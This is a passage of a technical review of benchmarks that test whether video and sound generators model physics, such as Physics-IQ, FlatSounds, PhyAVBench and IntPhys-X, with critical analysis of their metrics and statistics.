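Owens and colleagues also tested what the network had learned about materials. They trained a classifier to name the material from real impact sounds, which it did with 45.8 per cent accuracy, against 5.9 per cent by chance. On the network's predicted sounds, the same classifier reached 22.7 per cent. The network in this test was trained from scratch, so everything it had learned about materials came from predicting sound. This is good evidence that cross-modal prediction can teach a model to distinguish materials without labels, but it is not evidence about stiffness or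 density, which the study did not measure. Sound was also not an especially effective training signal. Visual features from the sound-trained network identified the material 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for features from a network trained to name objects in photographs, although that network had many more training images.

### How researchers score generated sound now

Listening studies are slow, so developers rely mainly on automatic scores. *MMAudio* (2024), which presents a model that generates sound from video and text, uses a typical set:

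- Distribution distance compares the generated sounds as a group with the real ones as a group.
- A second comparison, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, checks whether a sound classifier assigns similar categories to the generated and real sounds.
- Audio quality is usually the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each sound confidently and the whole set is varied.
- Semantic match is the similarity between the video's code and the sound's code in ImageBind, a contrastively trained model.
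- Synchronisation is another network's estimate, in seconds, of how far the sound is out of step with the picture.

The usual distribution distance is the Fréchet distance. A pretrained network converts every sound into a list of features, and the distance is

FD = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated sounds, the Σ terms are their covariances (how the features vary together), and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. The formula contains nothing about which sound belongs to which video.

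A model could get excellent scores with every pitch wrong. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of full and empty glasses, all struck with a spoon, and the model gives every full glass the ring of an empty one and vice versa. The set of sounds has not changed, so the Fréchet distance is exactly zero. The Inception Score is also unchanged, because it doesn't use the video. A classifier still labels every sound as a struck glass, so the categories match. ImageBind may well not capture the water level and give the two rings similar codes. If each ring starts when the spoon lands, synchronisation is perfect too.

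Published results also show that a model can do well on some of these scores and badly on others. Removing the features that help MMAudio with timing doubled its average timing error from 0.48 to 0.97 seconds, yet slightly improved its Fréchet distance, audio quality and semantic match. Of the models that *MMAudio* compares, an older system called Seeing and Hearing had the best semantic match, because it adjusts its output to raise that score. Its onset accuracy on the drumstick videos, which measures whether the impacts come out right, was 0.12, compared with 0.76 for the smallest version of MMAudio.

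Synchronisation is the score most closely linked to a physical cause, since the model has to find the moment of contact. But a model could do this by learning to make a noise whenever a moving stick suddenly stops. Most of these measures remain standard, and both *AudioX-Turbo* (2026) and *Visual Representation Matters* (2026) use them. Li, Gururani and colleagues compared realism metrics with human preference in FlatSounds, their benchmark of single-factor tests.

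### Comparing generated video with filmed experiments

Standard scores for generated video have similar gaps. Some compare pixels and others compare the overall statistics of real and generated clips, but none directly checks whether objects move correctly. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) therefore filmed real experiments and compared models' predictions with what happened. Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 scenarios from solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. They ran each scenario twice and filmed it from three angles, which makes 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a text description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

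The camera never moves, so changing pixels show where something is moving. Three of the four measures compare the moving regions in the real and generated videos by dividing the area where both show motion by the area where either does. One is based only on where motion occurs, another on where and when, and the third on where and how much. The fourth measure is the average squared difference between pixels. Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues set 100 as the score that a second real take would get.

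The best of eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that takes several frames as input, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0. To measure realism, the researchers showed pairs of real and generated videos to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts video, and asked it to pick out the generated one. It was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora's videos, close to guessing, and 75 to 87 per cent of the time for the other models' videos. Sora's videos were therefore the most realistic by this measure, even though Sora had the lowest physics score.

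Across all eight models, the correlation between realism and physics was −0.46, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.249). Motamed and colleagues concluded that visual realism does not imply physical understanding. That conclusion is sound, but eight models are too few to show that the two are "unrelated", as they also claim. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.88 to 0.36, and the published scores without Sora give a correlation of about +0.2. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots when the prompt asked for a fixed camera, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a physical error.

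Individual videos show this more clearly than the correlation does. In a scenario where someone lowers a burning match into water, Runway Gen 3 made a candle appear as soon as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it. The sequence was impossible, even though every frame looked realistic. In an early trial, Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it began generating, presumably because most pool tables are green. This mistake is much like replacing an odd rustle with a typical one.

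People noticed the physical errors easily. When Motamed and colleagues asked participants which of two videos was more physically plausible, participants chose the real video over the generated one in 197 of 200 trials. When both videos were generated, participants favored the model with the higher Physics-IQ score in three of four pairings, which suggests that the benchmark measures something people can see.

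Newer generators still combine realism with poor physics. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested six of them on scenes with two objects whose motions must have a fixed relationship. For example, two blocks of different mass that slide down identical ramps should arrive together, whatever the frame rate or scale of the video. For most of the tests, the score is

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

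where F₁ and F₂ are quantities that should be equal, such as the two arrival times. All six models scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common measure of visual quality, but their averages on *Principia* ranged from 0.15 to 0.42. Visual quality clearly failed to separate the better models from the worse ones. A high score on a single test needs care, though. Google's Omni scored 0.85 with the sliding blocks, which a model could also achieve by moving any two similar objects in the same way. On the tests of momentum, where the two objects should move different distances, no model exceeded 0.08.

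### The latest Physics-IQ scores

The Physics-IQ benchmark also had faults. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the benchmark's creators, found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant motion in 59. One prompt did not indicate how fast a ball was rolling towards a rubber duck, so a model could reasonably show the ball stopping before it reached the duck. The team rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant motion and changed the scoring formula so that every video counts equally.

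The corrections changed the ranking of the six models tested. Better prompts alone raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. With the old prompts, Sora 2 had scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, but its score had dropped to 12.7 by April 2026. A score for a commercial model therefore applies only to the date of the test.

Two later papers, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) and *Get the Next Moment Right* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), report newer models' scores on the corrected benchmark.

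| Model | Score from one frame | Score from three seconds of video | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 42.7 | 48.0 | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 | 37.7 | *World Models Need a Physical Registry* |
| MiniMax H3 | 36.4 | 42.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| LTX-2.5 | 25.4 | 44.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | not tested | Rädsch and colleagues |
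| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 | not tested | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | not tested | Rädsch and colleagues |

The two results for MiniMax H3 differ by up to five points, so small gaps between models mean little. But scores have risen by much more than that since 2025. The best score on the original benchmark was once 29.5. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports 43.8 for Nvidia's largest model working from one frame, and by June 2026 the record was 62.6, set by a method that uses a separate predictive model to guide generation and choose among several candidate videos.

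*World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports some of the highest scores on the corrected benchmark, 51.2 from one frame and 55.1 from three seconds of video, for a model with extra internal slots that hold a forecast of the scene. But for these scores, the researchers trained the model on the benchmark's centre-camera videos and tested it on the left and right views, so it had already seen the same experiments from another angle. Without any Physics-IQ footage in training, the method still raised the smaller Cosmos 3 model's one-frame score from 37.3 to 43.6.

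The remaining errors are often large. Liu and colleagues checked 100 videos each from MiniMax H3 and a version of Wan 2.2 by hand, and found that most failures were missing or wrong events. In one video, a ball that should have rolled down a glass panel went back onto the table. To reduce such failures, they had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, plan the next event and steer the generator towards it. This raised MiniMax H3's score for continuing a video from 42.9 to 47.4. The gain shows that outside knowledge can improve the output, but it doesn't show that the video generator has learned more physics.

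Even a high Physics-IQ score would leave some doubt about what in a scene a model responds to. The benchmark includes useful contrasts, such as dropping a kettlebell or a piece of paper onto a pillow, but it scores each video separately. A model could earn partial credit on both videos by making the pillow sink a little.

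## Changing one physical factor at a time in generated sound

Scoring the difference between two matched videos closes this loophole, because a pillow that sinks equally under both objects then counts as a failure. FlatSounds, the benchmark from Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to models that add sound to silent video. The researchers filmed 185 short clips of everyday objects indoors on smartphones and arranged them into 178 pairs, each differing in one physical factor. A jar of coins might replace a jar of sand, or someone might clap in a stairwell instead of a furnished living room, where the sound should fade faster. Another 90 tests use a single clip. For example, the generated pitch should rise when someone plays ascending piano keys, and identical taps should sound alike.

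### From two videos to a verdict

In one pair of videos, someone strikes a jar, first with little in it and then with more. Li and colleagues locate each impact from peaks in the recorded sound and check the results by hand. They then stretch or compress parts of the second video until its impacts line up with those in the first, so that timing cannot explain a difference in sound. A model generates ten soundtracks for each silent clip, each from a different random starting point.

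A program measures the pitch just after each impact and averages it over the clip. If the jar holds liquid, French's formula for struck glasses predicts a lower pitch for the fuller jar. Suppose the generated pitch drops from 600 Hz to 560 Hz. This 40 Hz drop is in the right direction, but it counts as a success only if it exceeds both 2 per cent of the mean pitch, about 12 Hz here, and a quarter of the typical spread in the measurements. A smaller change or a soundtrack with no detectable impact counts as a failure.

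Each success also has a weight. Half of the weight is the share of visible impacts that have a sound at the right time. The other half is how well the sound fits the scene according to CLAP, a contrastively trained model of sounds and text. A success counts as 0.7 if 80 per cent of the impacts have a sound at the right time and the CLAP score is 0.6. Li and colleagues call the final average "confidence", although it doesn't measure how sure a model is.

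The pitch measurement can occasionally make a right answer look wrong. To correct octave errors, the program divides any pitch above 1,200 Hz by a whole number, starting with 2. If a generated jar rang at 1,300 Hz when nearly empty and 1,100 Hz when full, the program could record a rise from 650 to 1,100 Hz instead of a fall.

### What the confidence scores mean

Li and colleagues tested five systems: MMAudio, HunyuanVideo-Foley, ThinkSound, FoleyCrafter and MMAudio-Phys, their own version of MMAudio further trained on captions that describe physical detail. They ran each system with and without a caption for the clip. Confidence ranged from 0.205 to 0.306, and they concluded that all current models struggle with physical reasoning.

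The chance level for these scores is below 0.5. Suppose the pitch of a model's sound changes at random between the two clips, following a bell curve around zero, and the threshold is a quarter of the curve's standard deviation. About 80 per cent of the changes are then large enough to count, and half of those go the right way. With a weight of 0.7, the expected score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. This rough estimate doesn't apply to the tests where nothing should change, but it suggests that the best overall score, 0.306, may be only slightly better than chance.

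It is also unclear how well a perfect model could score. The timing program finds 97 per cent of the impacts in the real recordings, but Li and colleagues give no confidence score for those recordings. The results are good evidence that none of these models responds reliably to a change in one factor, but they don't show clearly how far each model falls short.

Averaged over the ten sets of results, the models scored 0.28 to 0.29 on three measures of how a sound's energy spreads over frequencies and how quickly that spread changes. They scored about 0.23 on how fast a sound starts and how fast it decays, and 0.20 on the balance between direct sound and echoes. Li and colleagues infer that models capture frequency better than fine timing. Category recall could explain part of this pattern. Many of the clips feature glass, metal or wood, and many pairs test whether a harder material sounds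 brighter. A model can pass such a test just by recognising the material, whereas recognising a jar doesn't help in the jar test, because both clips show one.

The measure agrees with human preferences, but the evidence is limited. In 578 comparisons, people chose between two soundtracks for the same video, and the resulting ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking by confidence. With only five models, a random order would match at least that well one time in 24. The share of impacts with a well-timed sound also had a correlation of 0.9 with people's ranking, so they may have been responding to timing rather than physics. They had been told to consider both, as well as any sounds that didn't belong.

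The human ranking is unstable. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates after every comparison, and puts HunyuanVideo-Foley just above MMAudio-Phys. Yet Li and colleagues found that when people compared the two directly, they preferred MMAudio-Phys 60 per cent of the time and HunyuanVideo-Foley 34 per cent. Ranking the five models by average win rate instead would match the confidence order exactly.

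### Do the models get their physics from captions?

Li and colleagues call the models "naive script-readers", arguing that they get any physical information they use from the caption and use the video mainly for timing. If that were right, removing the caption should sharply lower the physics scores.

The damage is small. The table also gives an adjusted score, the confidence divided by the model's average weight. It roughly estimates how often the sound changed correctly, regardless of its timing and general fit. The adjustment assumes that a low weight reduces a model's score, as the description of the method suggests.

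| Model | Confidence with caption | Confidence without | Adjusted, with caption | Adjusted, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAudio-Phys | 0.306 | 0.289 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| HunyuanVideo-Foley | 0.305 | 0.296 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ThinkSound | 0.228 | 0.219 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| MMAudio | 0.226 | 0.221 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| FoleyCrafter | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

FoleyCrafter appears to do worse with a caption, but its share of well-timed impacts also falls from 83 to 67 per cent, which lowers its weights. After the adjustment, the caption helps it slightly. The adjusted gain is 0.02 or less for every model, so captions contribute little to physical correctness on this test. The models may rely on the video instead, or their sounds may have so little physical correctness that removing the caption can't reduce it much.

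A larger gain came from training. Without a caption at test time, MMAudio scored 0.221 and MMAudio-Phys scored 0.289. Physical detail in the training captions may therefore have taught the model to make better use of the video instead of relying on a caption. But some of the gain may have come from the videos used in the extra training, which included Owens and colleagues' drumstick videos and Bagad and colleagues' recordings of pouring water. These resemble some of the test clips.

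The finding about timing is more consistent. All five models caught more of the annotated impacts without a caption, and their timing errors were smaller. For two models, the increase in impacts caught is within the published margins of error. HunyuanVideo-Foley caught 68.6 per cent without a caption and 65.2 per cent with one, while MMAudio caught 32.0 and 31.1 per cent. On a larger collection of internet videos, every model also had a better score on a separate measure of synchronisation without captions. Li and colleagues suggest that the text competes with the visual cues for timing.

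### Measuring the size of the change

FlatSounds checks only the direction of a change, so a model that lowers the jar's pitch by a semitone can score as well as one that lowers it by an octave. *PhyAVBench* (Xie, Lei and colleagues, 2025) measures direction and size together. It contains 337 groups of paired prompts that differ in one physical condition and do not mention the expected sound. In one pair, a spoon strikes a wine glass in both prompts, but in the second a hand then presses against the glass to stop it vibrating. Other pairs compare honey with water, or blowing across an empty bottle with blowing across a full one.

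To find out how the real sounds differ, 184 people recorded 11,605 new videos, an average of 17 per prompt. CLAP turns every sound into a list of numbers. Subtracting the average for one condition from the average for the other gives the real change, and the same subtraction for two generated sounds gives the generated change. The score is

CPRS = ½ (c + f), where c = ½ (cos θ + 1) and f = exp(−5 (p − 1)²)

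θ is the angle between the generated and real changes, and p is how far the generated change goes in the real direction, where 1 is the full distance. A perfect match scores 1. If the sound doesn't change in the real direction at all, cos θ and p are both zero but the score is still about 0.25, so the useful part of the scale starts at about 0.25.

OpenAI's Sora 2 had the best of the 17 sets of results, at 0.451. MMAudio led the models that add sound to existing video with 0.400, and the lowest score was 0.273. The Sora 2 and MMAudio scores are only loosely comparable. Sora 2 had to generate both picture and sound, and Xie and colleagues tested it on only 100 prompt pairs because of the cost. MMAudio received real footage for all 337 groups, so it couldn't fail by generating the wrong scene.

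The distance p is easier to interpret than the combined score. Its average was 0.39 for Sora 2 and 0.29 for MMAudio, so on average their sounds moved in the correct direction by less than half the real amount. Results varied widely between prompts, and some changes went the wrong way. Random differences between two generated sounds can lower cos θ even for a good model, but they tend to cancel out in the average of p. These averages therefore suggest a weak response to the physical condition.

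CLAP may not be sensitive to the physics. Xie and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other models in its place. MMAudio stayed first in its group both times, but Sora 2 dropped to third among the text-driven models with one of the replacements. In a separate test, 74 participants rated how well the change in sound fitted the change in the prompt. Their average ratings correlated with CPRS at 0.92, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary measure of whether the sound fits the text. This is reasonable support for CPRS, although it comes from 20 prompt groups.

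The two benchmarks give different results for room acoustics. Reverberation was among the easiest categories in Xie and colleagues' benchmark, with an average score of 0.407, while the balance between direct sound and echoes was the hardest measure in FlatSounds. The difference may come from the input. A prompt can name a bathroom or a gymnasium, but Li and colleagues admit that a video rarely makes a room's acoustics clear.

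### When an action changes the scene

Cui and colleagues test change within a single clip. Their benchmark, AV-Phys Bench, has 268 ordinary prompts for models that generate video and sound together. Some describe a steady scene, such as a spinning coin. Others describe an action that changes the sound's source, such as turning up a volume knob, or its surroundings, such as shutting a ringing alarm clock in a foam-lined box. Another 53 prompts describe something physically impossible.

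Three people judge every clip against a list of yes-or-no statements. A clip passes on physics only if the majority answers yes to every statement about the picture, the sound and the match between them.

| Model | Steady scene | Action changes the source | Surroundings change | All ordinary prompts | Impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.552 | 0.722 | 0.660 | 0.208 |
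| Kling 3.0 Omni | 0.433 | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.189 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.315 | 0.124 | 0.139 | 0.216 | 0.113 |

The best of four open-source models passed 9.7% of the ordinary prompts. All three commercial models did worse when an action changed the sound source. In one Seedance 2.0 clip, someone struck xylophone bars from longest to shortest, but the notes rose and fell instead of climbing steadily. Veo 3.1 gave a small dog the same deep bark as a large one. When Kling 3.0 Omni showed a speaker sinking underwater mid-sentence, the voice stayed almost fully intelligible. Each of these clips contained the right objects and the right kind of sound, and might well score high on standard realism metrics.

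The strict scoring gives the models lower scores than a more lenient method would. Veo 3.1 passed on 22 per cent of the ordinary prompts, but its clips satisfied 55 per cent of the physics statements on average. The figures for Seedance 2.0 are 66 and 84 per cent, and it leads the other two models by a wide margin under either method.

Most of the prompts also state the correct outcome. The alarm clock prompt says that the ringing becomes much quieter and muffled, so a model could succeed by following the text. Cui and colleagues removed the outcome from 195 prompts and generated new clips with Seedance 2.0. Its pass rate fell from 0.626 to 0.595, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.49). So Seedance 2.0 usually doesn't need the prompt to state the outcome. It may still have learned from its training videos that things in closed boxes sound muffled, without representing how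 foam absorbs sound.

### Prompts for impossible physics

A system with a causal model of physics that it can manipulate might be able to show what would happen under different laws. Cui and colleagues therefore asked for clips of a cat that barks like a dog, thunder that comes before lightning, and a voice that becomes clearer when a helmet visor closes. For these prompts, a clip passes only if it contains the requested violation.

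Seedance 2.0 passed on 11 of the 53 impossible prompts, Kling 3.0 Omni on 10 and Veo 3.1 on 6. Seedance 2.0's pass rate fell the most from its level on the ordinary prompts, by 69 per cent compared with 45 and 48 per cent for the others, mostly because it started much higher.

Cui and colleagues think Seedance 2.0 has strong physical expectations that prompts cannot override. Some of its clips fit this account. When a prompt asked for a ball that makes a splashing sound on a dry gym floor, the model added a thin layer of water. In the helmet clip, closing the visor muffled the voice, as it would in reality. They attribute the poor results from Kling 3.0 Omni and Veo 3.1 to both weaker physical expectations and a failure to follow the instruction.

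A model that knows only which sights and sounds occur together could produce the same clips and the same low pass rate. Training videos with a splash nearly always show water, so such a model would add water too. Poor instruction following could also lower the pass rate by itself, because these prompts describe scenes that hardly ever appear in training data. The pass rate would also be low if a model represented the physics accurately but had no way to change one law in response to a prompt while keeping the others fixed.

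A high pass rate would be just as hard to interpret. A model can make a cat bark by replacing one familiar sound with another, which requires no knowledge of acoustics. Reversing the effect of the visor is a better test because the model has to change the voice in a particular way.

Prompts for strange but possible scenes would help to separate these explanations. For example, a prompt could describe a hidden loudspeaker that plays a splash whenever a ball lands on a dry floor. The picture and sound would be almost the same as in the impossible version. If a model failed on both, the cause would probably be difficulty with the instruction or the rare combination of picture and sound, rather than a tendency to follow real physics.

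### Supplying the mass and speed

Another way to find out what information a generator lacks is to supply it. *PAVAS* (Oh, Takida and colleagues, 2025) gave a generator similar to MMAudio estimates of the mass and speed of every moving object in the video. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, lists the moving objects and estimates their masses in kilograms. Other networks trace each object's outline and reconstruct its position in three dimensions, and the distance it travels between frames gives its speed. A small added network feeds these numbers into the generator.

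To test the result, the researchers compared the strength of each impact sound with the kinetic energy that the object lost:

energy lost = ½ m (v₁² − v₂²)

where m is the mass and v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after the impact. A 0.6 kg basketball that lands at 4 metres per second and leaves at 3 loses 2.1 joules. At half those speeds it loses a quarter as much, and the bounce should be quieter.

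Oh and colleagues calculated the correlation between energy loss and sound strength for 272 impacts in ten categories, such as hammering nails and bouncing basketballs, using both real and generated audio. The gap between the real and generated correlations was 0.378 for PAVAS, 0.536 for MMAudio and between 0.566 and 0.758 for seven older systems. In a user study, 27 participants rated PAVAS 4.37 out of 5 for physical plausibility and MMAudio 3.90. They also rated PAVAS higher for audio quality and timing, so they may just have liked its soundtracks more.

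The generator uses the added numbers. When Oh and colleagues replaced them all with placeholders, the Fréchet distance from real audio rose from 47.4 to 64.5, slightly worse than MMAudio's 60.6. Adding the numbers to a smaller version improved its distance, but training it for longer without them did not. Adding speed cut the average timing error from 0.483 to 0.446 seconds, while adding mass alone left it at 0.480. Speed may therefore help partly by making it clearer when an object hits something.

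The correlation test favours PAVAS because it calculates energy loss from the same kind of estimates that PAVAS receives as input. If an estimate is wrong, a soundtrack that follows the error can still score well. The mass estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.2 on a set of 500 household products. A fairer test would use objects of known mass filmed at known speeds.

The improvement still shows that the original generator was failing to extract or use helpful information in the video, because all the added numbers came from that footage, with help from networks trained on other data. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the visual part of these systems is a bottleneck. But giving a generator an object's mass does not teach it to infer mass from how the object moves. The vision-language model may estimate a basketball's mass just by recognising the ball, and it could give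 the same answer for one filled with sand.

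## Whether models can match a sound to the event that made it

A model that generates a soundtrack can fail for reasons unrelated to physics, such as producing poor audio or not following the prompt. Matching tests avoid these problems because the model only has to choose between two finished clips. IntPhys-X, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues presented in November 2026, is the most controlled test of this kind.

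### How the test works

Each item starts with two clips, ideally identical except for one attribute. Suppose a drumstick hits a pot twice in clip A and three times in clip B. The model might get the sound of clip A and choose between the silent videos of A and B. In other items, it gets a silent video and chooses between two sounds. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. Either option could be correct, depending on which sound or video the model is given, so it can't find the answer by looking for something odd in one of the options.

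The pairs differ in one of five ways:

- Count: one clip has a different number of impacts.
- Timing: both clips have the same number of impacts, but one impact comes at a different moment.
- Size: the struck objects differ in size, and larger ones sound lower.
- Material: the struck objects differ in material.
- Location: the sound source is in a different place, which stereo sound reveals.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues used 3D graphics software to render 5,000 synthetic items for each attribute, and filmed 1,000 real items for each attribute except location. They did not train any model on the benchmark.

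The count test is similar to the timing test. The impacts that both clips share happen at the same moments, so a model can find the wrong option without counting, by detecting one impact that has no matching sound.

### Learning when a sound happens

The main comparison is between JEP-AV, which learns by predicting across sight and sound, and PE-AV, a larger contrastive model. PE-AV represents a whole stretch of video with a single code, which can record that someone hit a drum without recording when.

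JEP-AV processes picture and sound in a single network and places both on the same timeline. When its student network predicts one of the teacher's half-second summaries, it doesn't have to reproduce the summary number by number. Instead, it predicts how closely the summary resembles each of 1,024 learned reference patterns, called prototypes. The resemblances form a probability distribution, q_t for the teacher and q_s for the student, and training minimises

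KL(q_t ‖ q_s) + 0.5 × H(q_t) − 10 × H(q̄)

The first term measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. H is entropy, which is high when a distribution is spread out, and q̄ is the teacher's average distribution over many half seconds. The second term therefore makes the network assign each half second to a few prototypes, and the third makes it use all the prototypes about equally. Without the third term, the network could make prediction trivial by assigning everything to the same prototype. When the researchers removed that term, only 2.3 per cent of the prototypes stayed in use. The same loss also trains the network to fill in hidden parts of the picture from the rest of the picture, and likewise for sound.

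JEP-AV was trained on 1.8 million clips and PE-AV on 114 million. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the large version of each model, for Gemini-4 Argon, and for people who watched the videos at 30 frames per second. Gemini-4 Argon is Google's general-purpose model, which gives text answers to questions about video and sound.

| Test | Humans | JEP-AV | PE-AV | Gemini-4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
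| Count, synthetic | 98.7 | 74.2 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Count, real | 99.3 | 76.9 | 64.9 | 78.2 |
| Timing, synthetic | 95.0 | 83.7 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| Timing, real | 94.5 | 78.4 | 61.8 | 76.2 |
| Size, synthetic | 89.9 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 65.8 |
| Size, real | 91.3 | 63.4 | 57.7 | 69.5 |
| Material, synthetic | 96.6 | 45.5 | 49.9 | 58.5 |
| Material, real | 93.5 | 66.6 | 67.7 | 79.0 |
| Location, synthetic | 94.5 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.9 |
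| Average | 94.8 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 65.3 |

JEP-AV and Argon have almost the same average score but different strengths. JEP-AV is far ahead on synthetic count and timing, while Argon is ahead on every size and material test. JEP-AV could not judge location because it takes only one audio channel. Argon received the stereo file but still scored at chance on location.

JEP-AV beats PE-AV by 12 to 28 points on count and timing, but its half-second predictions may not be the reason. An older model, M-JEPA, also uses one network for both modalities, but when it predicts one from the other, it predicts a single summary of the whole clip. Its smaller version scored 77.6 per cent on synthetic timing and 80.8 per cent on real timing, so predicting across modalities with a shared network seems to matter more than predicting in half-second steps.

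The scoring method may also have helped. For PE-AV, the researchers compared the codes of the query and each option directly. For JEP-AV and M-JEPA, they split each clip into eight half-second pieces and subtracted the clip's average code from every piece. This removes whatever stays constant, such as the room, and leaves what changes over time, which suits the count and timing tests. But a pot's size and material also stay constant, so the subtraction may have removed the visual evidence needed for the size and material tests.

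A second model from the same team, AVJ-WM, provides a partial check on whether subtracting averages produced the contrast between timing and physical properties. AVJ-WM predicts what comes next from JEP-AV's summaries. The researchers measured how much each pairing of picture and sound reduced its prediction error, without subtracting any averages. It scored 80.7 per cent on real count and 88.2 on real timing, the best of any model, but only 50.2 on real size and 57.5 on real material, so the contrast isn't just a product of the subtraction.

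This resembles what Li and colleagues found with generated soundtracks, where models placed many impacts correctly but responded poorly when a physical factor changed. To match an impact to its sound, a model must learn that contact makes noise at the moment it happens. This causal regularity is very simple, and a model can learn it from synchronisation alone.

### Category recall or unfamiliar graphics?

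Argon's accuracy on material falls from 79.0 per cent on real clips to 58.5 per cent on synthetic ones. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models like Argon recall how a recognised object typically sounds instead of inferring its material from what they see and hear. This would go unnoticed in tests on real recordings but show up with synthetic pairs that differ only in the attribute being tested.

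Argon's other scores suggest that this is probably not the whole explanation. It also loses 22 points on count and 21 on timing, where recalling an object's typical sound does not help in either version. Unfamiliarity with rendered video would explain all three drops. The researchers point out that rendered clips are unlike AVJ-WM's training data, and that model's timing score falls from 88.2 to 43.5 per cent.

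Low frame rates may be part of the problem, as general-purpose models often process only a few frames per second. People who saw the synthetic clips at two frames per second scored just 72.1 per cent on timing. But they scored 88.1 per cent on count, compared with 88.8 per cent on the real clips at the same rate, so a low frame rate alone is unlikely to explain Argon's 22-point drop on count.

Unfamiliarity with synthetic clips does not easily explain why Argon loses less than four points on size, and it fits JEP-AV's results poorly. When the clips are synthetic, JEP-AV loses less than three points on count and gains five on timing, so it handles rendered impacts well, yet its score on material falls by 21 points. That pattern is closer to what category recall predicts. I think recall is plausible for JEP-AV and unproven for Argon.

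The real pairs may also be easier to match. The researchers could keep all but one attribute fixed in a rendered pair, but they recorded the real clips by hand, so two filmed objects can differ in shape, weight or how someone hits them. Any of these differences could help a model match picture and sound. Some of the real material clips show someone pouring a material instead of hitting an object.

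An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying the objects shown and whether the clips are filmed or rendered. One set of clips would show familiar objects, such as a steel saucepan and a wooden chopping board. Another would show plain steel and wooden discs of the same size and shape. Each clip would have a filmed and a rendered version with the same recorded sound. If a model relies on recalling familiar objects, it should do well with the pan and board and badly with the discs in both versions. If rendering is the problem, it should do well on all the filmed clips and badly on all the rendered ones.

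Some of the objects should also sound different from most others in their category. A plastic wine glass makes a dull tap, so a model that relies on how wine glasses usually sound would wrongly choose the ring. The experimenters would need to ask the model to name the material in each silent clip, because a model that can't recognise rendered steel could choose the wrong sound even if it knows how steel sounds.

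A model could still pass the test with the discs by learning that steel rings and wood doesn't, so the test would also need to compare discs of the same material, such as steel discs of different thicknesses.

### Learning what a new sound means

In three further tests, the model first watches a clip that pairs actions with arbitrary sounds. It then has to use those pairings, so knowing how things normally sound doesn't help.

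The first test uses a toy like the electronic game Simon, with five coloured lights that each have their own tone. The model is shown the lights flashing, then must match a new sequence of tones to a sequence of lights, or the reverse. The wrong option differs from the right one in one step. In Random Walk, two characters hop left and right on a board, with a different sound for each character and direction. The model is then given only the sounds of more hops and must pick the picture that shows where the characters end up. In 3-Cups, a ball sits under one of three cups, and each pair of cups makes its own sound when swapped. The model is given the sounds of three or four swaps and must identify which cup the ball is under.

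| Test | Humans | Gemini-4 Argon | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 90.3 | 66.1 | Yes, but one mismatched step rules out an option |
| Random Walk | 84.7 | 60.9 | No, counting the hops is enough |
| 3-Cups | 84.4 | 50.8 | Yes |

Argon was the only model clearly above chance on the first two tests, and no model beat chance on 3-Cups. In 3-Cups, a model has to track the ball's position after every swap, because the order of the swaps matters. For example, swapping the left and middle cups and then the middle and right cups moves a ball from left to right, but the same two swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle.

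Argon used the easier methods inconsistently. Villar-Corrales and colleagues asked it to explain 400 of its answers. In 45 per cent of the Simon items, its explanation described checking only the step where the options differed. Those answers were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent when the explanation described following the whole sequence. On Random Walk, its explanations nearly always described following every hop, and a hint that counting was enough raised its accuracy from 60.9 to 75.7 per cent. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but the hint's effect does not depend on the explanations.

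AVJ-WM stayed at or near chance on all three tests, with a best score of 54.5 per cent on Simon. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the cause, because in a separate experiment an earlier showing of a scene still improved the model's predictions after 48 seconds of other footage. In the tests with new sounds, its predictions favoured sounds that had already occurred in the clip, but not specifically the one that belonged to the light or move on screen.

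The human scores on these three tests are somewhat too high because the researchers excluded anyone who got half or fewer of a test's items right, to remove people who weren't paying attention. For 3-Cups, this removed 44 people and 357 of roughly 1,250 answers. With them included, the human score would be at most about 75 per cent, which is still far above any model's.

Unlike the matching tests, these tests require a model to work out the result of a sequence of actions. A person who has learned that a certain beep means "swap the left and middle cups" can do this even for a sequence nobody has shown them. Doing so requires a representation of the current state and a rule for how each action changes it, which are two of the main parts of a world model. However, a low score could mean either that the model failed to track the ball or that it never learned which sound meant which swap. Asking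 the model to name each swap as it hears the sound would help distinguish the two.

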